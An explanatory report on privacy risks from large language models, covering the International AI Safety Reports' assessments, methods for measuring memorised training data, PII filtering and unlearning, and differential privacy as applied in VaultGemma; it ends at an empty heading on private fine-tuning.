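# Privacy risks from general-purpose AI and the limits of privacy-preserving methods

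## What the 2024 Interim Report said about privacy

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, most of it from the internet. Much of that text is about real people, many of whom don't know about this use and didn't agree to it. The models can sometimes reproduce text they were trained on. Users also give them confidential material, and the models make it easier to find out about strangers. Engineers have proposed technical protections, with mixed success.

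The *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), usually known as the Interim Report, gave governments their first joint scientific assessment of risks from general-purpose AI. The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had agreed to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The UK government published the report on 17 May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit the following week. The experts had about six months. To avoid conflicts of interest, they took no submissions from companies, so they worked mainly from published research. The report covers privacy in two short sections, 4.3.5 on the risks and 5.5 on the protections.

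### How a model learns from personal data

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a few digits. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A chatbot writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and predicting again.

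The model learns to predict the next word from text called training data. In Bengio's example, the model gets the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. At first it guesses at random. After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right answer slightly more probable. The basic procedure doesn't distinguish private facts from public ones. If a page in the training data gives a plumber's home address, training makes that street name more probable after the plumber's name, just as it makes "Paris" more probable after "the capital of France is".

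Most of this learning happens in pretraining, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is a later round of training on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as examples of good answers or a hospital's own records. A prompt is the input a user gives the finished model. Answering a prompt does not normally change the weights, so a secret in a prompt is held in a different place from a secret in the training data and can leak in different ways.

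Personal data, which many papers call "personally identifiable information" (PII), is information relating to a person who is or could be identified. The "could" matters because a job title, a small town and a date of birth may together single out one person even if none of them would alone.

### What counts as privacy

Bengio and the other experts wrote that privacy is difficult to define. They used a broad working definition, a person's right to control others' access to their sensitive or personal information, and divided privacy in AI into three parts. The first is the confidentiality of data that developers collect for training or that a system handles in use. The second is transparency and control, meaning that people can learn how AI systems use their information and can do something about it, for instance by opting out of training or by having a finished model "unlearn" facts about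 them. The third is harm to individuals or groups from the use or misuse of data.

This definition is wider than the one most engineering papers adopt, so proof that a model leaks nothing would settle only the question of confidentiality. A developer who trains on a blog without asking takes away the blogger's control, even if the model never repeats a word of the blog. A man who makes a fake nude picture from a colleague's public profile photo harms her without learning any secret.

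### The risks in section 4.3.5

The Interim Report's firmest evidence on privacy concerned leaked training data. Academic studies had shown that models may memorise some of what they train on. With the right inputs, users could infer information about individuals in the data or even reconstruct whole training examples. The report added that definitions of memorisation vary, which makes it hard to say anything concrete about the resulting harm. A researcher who counts only word-for-word copies will get a different rate from one who counts every text the model predicts unusually well, and neither rate measures how many people are harmed.

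The Interim Report warned of serious leaks from models trained on medical and financial records, but this was closer to a forecast than a finding. Its example of an existing medical system, Google's Gemini-Med, had learned only from anonymised public patient data, and nobody had yet studied how often such models reproduce their training data.

The 2024 Interim Report also considered chatbots that keep learning from their users' conversations. Such a chatbot might repeat one user's conversation to another, though the report's experts knew of no well-documented case. That finding covers only leaks through learning, and a company can also expose its users' chats through a break-in or a programming error.

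The other half of section 4.3.5 deals with people who use AI to invade someone else's privacy. Powerful reverse image search and writing-style detection could let them identify a person and track them across platforms, or infer sensitive characteristics that the person never stated. Language models could also speed up searches for sensitive information on the open internet or in stolen datasets. Here the experts mostly described what systems "could" do. They cited studies that had found the relevant capabilities, but gave no figures for how often the inferences are correct.

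Deepfakes, by contrast, were clearly already causing harm. A deepfake is AI-generated audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but this is a share of videos and doesn't show how many people are affected. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% (roughly 350 respondents) said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. Victims who didn't know about such images could not report them.

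The usual countermeasures do little for the person shown in a fake. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that viewers recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%. But a fake nude can do damage even when everyone knows it is fake. Bengio and colleagues were more hopeful about removing sexual content from the training data of image models, which makes such pictures harder to produce. They also discussed logging everything a system generates, so that investigators can match a fake to its source. These logs also put privacy at risk, because they record what every user asked for.

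### The protections in section 5.5

Bengio and the other experts judged that existing technical tools are hard to scale to large models and can fail to give users meaningful control. Privacy techniques for training, the best known of which is differential privacy, can greatly reduce a model's accuracy and may not suit models trained on text. The experts saw more promise in pretraining on public data and applying strong guarantees only when adapting the model to sensitive records, but companies had rarely done this in production. Synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones, but if these are useful enough, they may carry as much information as the originals and permit mostly the same attacks. Secure computation, which keeps data hidden while a system processes it, had not been scaled to the largest models, and its costs might be prohibitive.

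Dashboards on some online services already give people some control over how companies use the data held under their accounts. The 2024 Interim Report suggested that AI developers could offer similar tools, which would let people view, correct, delete and trace their data, and perhaps receive a share of the money made from it.

Consent is much harder to obtain for public data. A social media platform can forbid outside developers to train on its posts, but the platform makes that decision for the people who wrote them, and any one platform holds only a small part of the web. The full report that followed, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added the case of people who post about others. Someone who appears in a friend's Facebook photo has not consented to its use in training and cannot withdraw it through her own account settings. Even people who can opt out often do not know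 that their data is used for training.

Opting out after training is harder still, because the data has already changed the model's weights. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the data's influence, but Bengio and the other experts found in 2025 that it often fails to remove the target information completely and can distort the model's other abilities.

Derived data does not name a person but lets others infer things about them. For example, a system might conclude from a commenter's slang that she grew up in Glasgow. No dashboard could have listed that fact beforehand, because nobody had recorded it. The Interim Report called for more research on derived data but offered no method for dealing with it.

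The Interim Report also acknowledged that some abuse, including stalking and non-consensual deepfakes, is hard to prevent by technical means. Some legal frameworks aim to hold the creators and distributors of such deepfakes accountable and to give victims remedies. Some recent regulations also require data minimisation (collecting and keeping only the data needed for a purpose) and purpose limitation, though the report's experts doubted how far either was achievable in a general-purpose system.

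Section 5.5 hardly covers the most obvious measure, removing personal data from the training set before training starts. It comes closest in its passage on synthetic data and its mention of data minimisation as a legal principle. Yet in the executive summary, the same experts wrote that simply minimising sensitive personal data in training "can substantially reduce privacy risks". A policymaker who read only section 5.5 would have been more pessimistic about training data than the experts apparently were. Bengio's full report filled this gap in 2025. It describes removing PII as feasible, cost-effective and effective, though incomplete, and ranks it ahead of privacy-preserving training for feasibility.

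### Three groups of people at risk

The 2025 report also sorts privacy risks better, dividing them into training risks, use risks and intentional harm risks. These affect, respectively, people in the training data, people who use the system, and people whom someone else uses it to investigate.

One woman can belong to all three groups. A developer trained a model on a web page that lists her old address. She asks a chatbot about her blood test results. A former partner uploads her holiday photos to another chatbot and asks where she lives now.

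A tester checks the risk from the old web page by trying to make the model produce the address without supplying it in the prompt. Developers have to protect against this risk before or during training, by filtering the page out or limiting how much the model can learn from it.

For the blood test, the tester instead has to trace the prompt and find out who stores it, who can read it, and whether the system passes any of it on. This matters more now that assistants look things up while they answer. In the 2025 report's example, a medical support tool reads a patient's record and then searches the web before replying to a clinician, and each step that sends data off the device adds to the risk of a leak. Running the model on the user's own phone and securing the servers that handle larger tasks can help protect the blood test results, but cleaning the training data would not.

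To test the holiday photo case, the tester needs pictures or posts from people whose details are already known, and counts how often the system infers those details correctly. The training data may contain nothing about this woman. The model needs only the photos in the prompt and a general knowledge of what places look like, so neither filtering nor differential privacy would stop it. Removing names from the material may not be enough either. The experts noted in 2025 that details such as drug habits or sexual preferences can often still be found in redacted text. The remaining options are to restrict what systems will do for their users, improve security generally, and rely on the law.

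Privacy protections for one group can harm another. A model that runs entirely on a phone keeps a patient's questions off the company's servers, but it also keeps a stalker's questions off them, which makes the stalker's misuse harder for the company to detect.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The full report of January 2025 has two sections on privacy, 2.3.5 on risks and 3.4.3 on technical methods. Its findings on actual harm were fairly reassuring. No major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user or commercial information, and researchers had found no evidence of explicit privacy violations using general-purpose AI. Bengio and the other experts treated the lack of reported leaks as some evidence of safety, because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but they also warned that some violations stay hidden for a long time. Disclosure rules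 also wouldn't reveal cases such as a man asking a chatbot about his neighbour. The finding of no explicit violations is hard to reconcile with the experts' own definition, which counts deepfakes as a privacy harm.

The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). It has no section on privacy because Bengio and colleagues had narrowed their subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because anyone had concluded that the privacy problem was solved. A footnote lists privacy among the topics that the 2025 report had covered, along with bias, environmental impact and copyright. The 2026 report still covers deepfakes, as a form of criminal misuse.

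For the broader concerns, Bengio and colleagues pointed to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, of which "human rights, information and democracy" is the closest to privacy. In Bengio's series, the January 2025 report is still the latest with a dedicated assessment of privacy protections.

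## Measuring memorised training data and reducing it by filtering

To protect the woman whose old address is on a web page, a developer first has to find out whether the model has memorised the address. A model has memorised a training text if it gives that text an unusually high probability because its weights store information about it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text. Most measurements start with extraction because it is easier to observe.

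### Discoverable extraction

In a test called discoverable extraction, a tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The model then generates 50 more tokens, picking the most probable one each time. If the output matches the rest of the passage exactly, the tester counts the passage as extracted. Repeating this for thousands of random passages gives an extraction rate. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, call this the most common procedure both in research and in companies' reports on new models.

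Requiring an exact match is strict, since a single changed comma counts as a failure. Testers can therefore allow a certain edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the real ending. Neither test reliably shows whether a model has revealed personal data. If the training text gives a plumber's address as 12 Mill Lane, an output with the right address but a missing comma fails the exact test, while an output with "14 Mill Lane" can pass the looser test even though the address is wrong.

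Tests that always pick the most probable token also miss some leaks, because chatbots normally pick at random among several likely tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B always picked the most probable token, it produced a slightly altered ending, which did not count as an exact match. With random picking, the same model produces the exact ending with probability 0.1431. Two slightly altered endings have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so at least about 36% of tries reproduce the passage exactly or almost word for word.

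A tester can calculate the probability that a model will produce a passage's exact ending by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. The model can compute these in one pass over the text, so the tester doesn't have to run it thousands of times. If each of 50 tokens has a 99% chance, the whole ending has a probability of 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 90% per token, it falls to about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose developers published its training data, on Wikipedia text. They found that 1.42% of passages were extractable when only the exact ending counted, and 2.57% when near matches counted too.

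Early studies by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, reviewed by Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, found that models reproduce more memorised text when they are larger, when the text is repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) only partly supports these findings for personal data. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries and tried to extract people's names. Success rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only a little after that, and larger models tended to reproduce more names. But in a model with one billion weights, the number of times a name occurred in the training data explained less than 24% of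 the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more.

Discoverable extraction is also an unusual way to use a model, since someone who can type in the first 50 tokens of a private letter probably already has the letter. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the test with more ordinary prompts on three models and checked every output against the full training data. Real openings of training documents produced 4 to 57 times as much near-verbatim text as everyday sentences did. In three of four comparisons, however, the models reproduced about as much text with no prompt as with the real openings, or more. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

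A model can also reveal personal details without being given the opening of a real text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. Together, the replies contained on average 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers had to check each address against that data, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists.

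### Telling memorisation from good prediction

Even a perfect match with the training data does not prove memorisation, because a good model can also guess the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. For Llama 2 13B, the method found a prompt that produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model could not have memorised Brunson's remark, so the method's success with Gretzky's line does not show that the model memorised that line, though it may well have.

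A matched comparison can help separate memorisation from prediction. The tester runs the same test on training texts and on similar texts that the model never saw. The model can't have memorised the unseen texts, so its success rate on them shows how much it can get right by prediction alone.

OLMo 2 32B was tested on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, with entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and on 5,000 unseen passages from entries dated 2024. Given a 50-token opening, the model reproduced the 10-token ending for 377 of the training passages (7.54%) and about 92 of the unseen ones (1.84%). Prediction alone would therefore explain about 92 of the 377 matches, so about 24% of the apparent extractions are false positives, though these figures don't show which ones. A test on training texts alone would have put memorisation at 7.54%,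 when the evidence supports about 5.7%.

Longer endings are much harder to guess. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training endings, against a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The false positives came from a single passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

Cooper and colleagues also made the comparison using probabilities. To allow at most 0.1% false positives, the tester ranks the 5,000 unseen passages by the probability of their endings and takes the fifth-highest value as the threshold. A training passage counts as memorised only if its ending is more probable than this threshold. After subtracting the expected false positives, this method found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with 50-token endings but only 1.06% with 10-token endings, although the raw extraction rate was far higher for the short endings. A passage below the threshold may still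 be memorised, since another prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

The result depends on how closely the 2024 Wikipedia entries match the training data. The 2024 entries may cover newer subjects that are harder to predict. If so, the baseline is too low, and some good guesses still count as memorisation.

The same difficulty has troubled research on membership inference, which means working out whether a given text or record was in the training data. Revealing that a psychiatric patient's file was in the training data could be sensitive even if the model never repeats any of it. But the results for language models are weak and disputed. In one study, the training texts and the unseen texts came from the same collection, and membership inference did little better than guessing. Critics replied that this setup makes the two sets of texts unusually alike. Other benchmarks separate the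 sets by date, and in some of these the sets differ so much that a program that only counts words can tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model.

Membership inference also adds little to extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 candidate endings for each passage and used various membership inference methods to pick the real one. Most of the methods did about as well as choosing the most probable candidate, and a few did slightly better. Earlier research they review found that texts vulnerable to membership inference are not necessarily the ones at risk of extraction, so a developer can't substitute one test for the other.

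### Memorised but out of reach

If a model produces a text with probability q on each independent try, an attacker who makes n tries has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of getting it at least once. At q = 0.001, 1,000 tries give about a 63% chance of success and 3,000 give about 95%. Anyone who can write a short script can make that many tries. At q = 10^-27, no feasible number of tries makes success likely, since even a trillion give only about a 10^-15 chance.

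Even a very small probability of generating a passage can be evidence that a model has memorised it. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage in the newer book. The thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. For *The Da Vinci Code* the threshold was 10^-21, equivalent to giving the right token about a 38% chance at each of the 50 steps. That is very good prediction for a novel, but producing such a passage with 95% certainty would still take about 3 × 10^21 tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 tries per second.

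By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 tries per passage would extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorization" only for text that beats the matched baseline and can be extracted in a realistic number of tries. The Interim Report warned that definitions of memorisation vary, and here the choice of definition changes the figure more than fivefold. The smaller figure matters for the risk that a stranger obtains a text, while someone who objects to having her data in the model at all would care about the larger one.

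Ahmed and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial production models can also output long passages of some copyrighted books despite their safeguards. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting such data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

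### Removing duplicates and personal data

A developer who finds too much memorisation can change the training data. Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages, is attractive because nobody has to decide what is private. It should reduce memorisation because repeated text is more likely to be memorised. It also targets the licences and templates that Barmina and colleagues found that models produced without a prompt.

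Heavily repeated texts are rarely the ones that matter for privacy. A licence that appears on 10,000 pages is not secret, but a phone number on a single page may be. Deduplication does not remove that page, and models can memorise text that occurs only once in their training data. The passages that Al Sahili and colleagues used each occur just once in the training data, and the model still reproduced many of them. Deduplication can also miss an email address that appears in 200 different newsletters, because the newsletters are not copies of each other.

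The developer can instead look for the personal data itself. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, suggest syntax-based filters, which search for strings with a certain form. An email address, for instance, is a run of characters followed by an @ sign and a domain. The developer can then delete the string or replace it with a placeholder. Names are harder to find because they have no fixed form, and "Rose" may be a person, a flower or a verb. To find the personal data in their hospital summaries, Szep and colleagues combined pattern searches with a language model and manual checks, which would be far too slow for text from the whole internet.

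Redaction protects people only if the developer trains on the redacted copy. Diffusion language models can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of only continuing it. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned such models on unredacted data and then gave them redacted versions to complete. This recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as prompting with the preceding text alone. If a hospital trained such a model on its full records and published a redacted version for researchers, an attacker could use the redacted records as prompts to recover what was removed. Tests that prompt only with the preceding text would underestimate this risk.

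The Interim Report (Bengio et al.) warns in its section on fairness that removing toxic or private text can also shift the demographic make-up of a dataset and so increase bias. Suppose a filter deletes every page with a home address, and small family businesses in one immigrant community usually put their home addresses online. The model would then learn less about that community, even though the filter does not use ethnicity as a criterion. A developer can check for this by comparing the share of text from or about different groups before and after filtering.

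### Excluding sources

Excluding a whole website is cruder but more dependable than searching every page for personal data. The EDPB suggests excluding sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data, as well as sites that clearly oppose scraping. People-search sites and patient forums would be obvious candidates. However, the developer also loses the site's other content, such as a forum's advice on side effects, and a person's details may still appear on other sites.

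A model can memorise training data even when its sources are carefully chosen. Comma, one of the models Barmina and colleagues tested, was trained only on openly licensed text and still reproduced parts of it. That is harmless if the text contains nothing private, but openly licensed text can contain personal data, including details of people other than the author.

### Unlearning after training

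Machine unlearning is meant for the many people who will object to the use of their data only after the model is finished. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that exact unlearning guarantees the same result as training again without their data. The obvious way to do this is to retrain from scratch. Researchers have reduced the computation needed by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, but this still takes too much computation for large language models.

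Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. Most methods fine-tune it on the data it should forget, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less probable. Later training can bring the material back, and it is hard to verify that the information is gone. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, note that examples planted in the training data can remain statistically detectable after unlearning. Their method weakens the link between the unwanted tokens and the internal signals the model uses to predict them. They compared it with other methods on models of up to 7 billion weights and showed that it can run on models of 70 billion.

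Approximate unlearning can still reduce leaks. Szep and colleagues trained a model to unlearn one set of names and tested it on different names. Unlearning balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did, though the results depended on which names they chose to unlearn. It also protected names outside the chosen set, so the model may have learned to avoid producing names in general, which helps prevent leaks but is not the same as erasing what the model knows about a particular person.

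### How one person's data affects another's

Retraining without someone's data is the most thorough form of unlearning, but even this can have side effects. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on this text, then gave it 25,000 short prompts from random web pages and searched the output for the addresses. They also ran experiments on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

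To simulate people opting out, Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The removed addresses no longer came out, but other people's addresses did. These prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds of removal. Removing a random 10% of the addresses had a similar effect. To account for chance variation between training runs, they also trained five models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than these did. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start, since the original model already gave them higher probabilities than the ones that never came out.

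Adding some people's data to a training set can also expose other people's data. When the training data included all the addresses in the researchers' collection instead of half, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Some increase was inevitable because there were more addresses to find, but the addresses already in the smaller set also became easier to extract. This happened in 41 of 45 comparisons between smaller and larger datasets, and in the most extreme case extraction rose about 7.5-fold.

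An address can also become extractable long after the model has seen it. Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and found that later copies revealed some addresses that earlier copies had not. They call this "assisted memorization", and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. Similar text usually triggered it. For example, training on text about other people called Anna or Keller might make anna.keller's address extractable. The researchers found 177 such cases, removed the later training text that overlapped with the names in the addresses and repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable afterwards.

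The experiments used fairly small models and only email addresses, so the effects may be larger or smaller for other personal data in today's commercial systems. After an opt-out, a developer who checks only that the person's own address has gone would miss other people's addresses that have newly appeared in the model's output. An address that passes the test today may also fail it after the next round of fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues therefore recommend testing for all the data used at any stage of a model's training.

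## Training with differential privacy and the other technical protections

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single piece of its training data. A filter protects only the details it finds, but this limit applies whatever the piece contains, so nobody has to decide what is private.

### What the guarantee means

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D, and then trains another on D′, which is the same dataset without one record. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the two sets of possibilities to be nearly alike. For every set of outcomes S:

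P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, and P[M(D) in S] is the probability that training on D gives a model in S. S could be all the models that give a certain plumber's address when asked. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. One record can raise the probability of any outcome by about 10% at ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by e², or about 7.4, at ε = 2. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit, and it should be well below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a program that picked one record out of a million at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition, with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

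Developers separately choose the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. It can be one text sequence, one document or everything from one person. The same ε gives a much weaker guarantee when the unit is a sequence than when it is everything from one person.

Differential privacy limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly says yes for 1% of the records that were not in the data can correctly say yes for at most about 7.4% of those that were. This limit rises quickly if the attacker tolerates more mistakes, reaching 88% at a false positive rate of 12%. Real attacks usually perform well below the limit.

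Repetition weakens the guarantee. If a text occurs five times, getting from D to a dataset without it takes five removals, each of which can change the probabilities by a factor of e². Together they can change them by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so the budget for that text is effectively ε = 10. At 1% false positives, the ceiling is far above 100%, so it sets no limit. Five copies always have less protection than one, though a more careful calculation can give a lower ceiling than this simple one.

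### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out the procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. Sample a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example. This is the list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction of that example.
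3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a fixed limit shrinks to that limit, so a very unusual example has no more pull than an ordinary one.
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the result.
5. Update the weights with the noisy average.
6. Account for the privacy spent so far, using the amount of noise, the batch size, the size of the dataset and the number of steps.

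In practice developers do the accounting first. They choose ε and calculate how much noise they need.

The noise has to hide one example's contribution, and clipping limits the size of that contribution regardless of batch size. A larger batch therefore spreads roughly the same amount of noise over more examples. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's model of that name, describes training one billion weights with batches of about 518,000 examples. The noise added to the sum of each batch's gradients had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. After averaging, the noise across all the weights has a total length of about 4% of the limit. With a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times the limit, which is far larger than the average gradient even if all the gradients pointed the same way. Larger batches also use each example more often, which weakens privacy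 somewhat, so the benefit eventually levels off.

The main drawback of training with differential privacy is the extra computation. VaultGemma's 100,000 updates processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times its whole dataset. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, or 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. Google's team cut the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to make the large batches feasible.

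McKenna and colleagues measured these trade-offs on models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights. With a budget of 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Extra computation also eventually stops helping much. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, this happens at around 10^20 operations, after which only more data or a looser privacy budget improves the model much. The Interim Report said in 2024 that privacy tools were hard to scale, and these results measure that difficulty for differentially private training.

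### VaultGemma's two test results

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google tested it for discoverable extraction on about a million samples of its training data and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. All the earlier and later Gemma models in the comparison, which Google trained without differential privacy, had memorised some text.

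The privacy unit is a single sequence, so the guarantee separately covers each of the roughly five sequences in a 5,000-token court judgment about one man. Google's sampling could also put the same document into the training data up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post announcing VaultGemma that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. The woman whose old address is on one web page is therefore well protected, but she may not be if thirty people-search sites have copied it.

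Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested for this weakness in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and always continue the same way there. VaultGemma reproduced the ending exactly for 7.6% of 14,460 such passages, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, neither of which has VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. With five random tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

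Both results are consistent with the guarantee. A random sample of training data consists mostly of text with few copies, for which ε = 2 is a real constraint. For a passage with five copies, the simple bound rises to ε = 10. But Diwan and colleagues counted the copies in the Pile, and Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders can't tell how many times the model was trained on each passage.

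They also ran no matched test on unseen texts, so some of the 7.6% may reflect good prediction rather than memorisation. At least some of it is almost certainly memorisation, because in one example the model completed the second half of a SHA1 hash, a string of characters that is practically impossible to guess. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is harder to interpret, because that model has about twice as many weights and predicts text better in general. It would guess more endings correctly even if it had memorised no more.

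Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is" to VaultGemma. Two of the replies contained details of real people. This could be coincidence because the first names are so common, and the researchers do not present it as proof of memorisation.

### The cost in accuracy

On standard benchmarks VaultGemma is roughly level with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

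| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so differentially private training does not account for the whole gap. Still, it makes sense that the gap is widest on TriviaQA. Many of its answers are facts that appear in few places, and the private training procedure treats rare facts about historical events the same way as rare facts about ordinary people.

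Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models tend to make up facts they haven't learned rather than leave them out. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, the privately trained VaultGemma scored 39.5%, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2, which was released before any of these articles were written, scored 39.1%. Another language model did the scoring and is an imperfect judge, but in a related experiment human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

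Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the model's predictions, which moves probability from the right word to wrong ones. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even those that occurred 60 times per pass. VaultGemma did learn repeated text at ε = 2, probably because its batches were much larger. ε alone therefore doesn't show how much a model can learn.

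Differentially private training also has mathematical limits. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) studied one pass over the data, divided into M updates. They proved that unless the noise is at least 1/√(2 ln M) times the clipping limit, a worst-case attacker can do substantially better than guessing. For 10,000 updates the threshold is 0.23. Below it, the attacker can reduce both the false positive and false negative rates to about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a million updates lower the threshold only to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at these levels already reduced accuracy considerably.

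Private training is still possible despite the proof. VaultGemma's noise of 0.61 is well above the threshold, though its developers needed very large batches to train with that much noise. The worst-case attacker also sees every noisy update during training, whereas a chatbot's users see only its answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) similarly objects that DP-SGD protects the weights when most deployed models expose only outputs. Protecting the weights is still the right aim for a model like VaultGemma, because anyone can download them.

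Ertan and van Dijk also point out that most developers shuffle their data and work through it in order, but calculate ε as if they had drawn each batch independently at random. The real guarantee can then be weaker than the reported one. VaultGemma's team did use a close approximation of independent sampling and accounted for it.

No larger language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy appears to have been released since VaultGemma, which Ramesh and colleagues still used as their example in 2026. VaultGemma has a billion weights, which is small by current standards, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for a model people would choose as a general assistant.

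### Private fine-tuning

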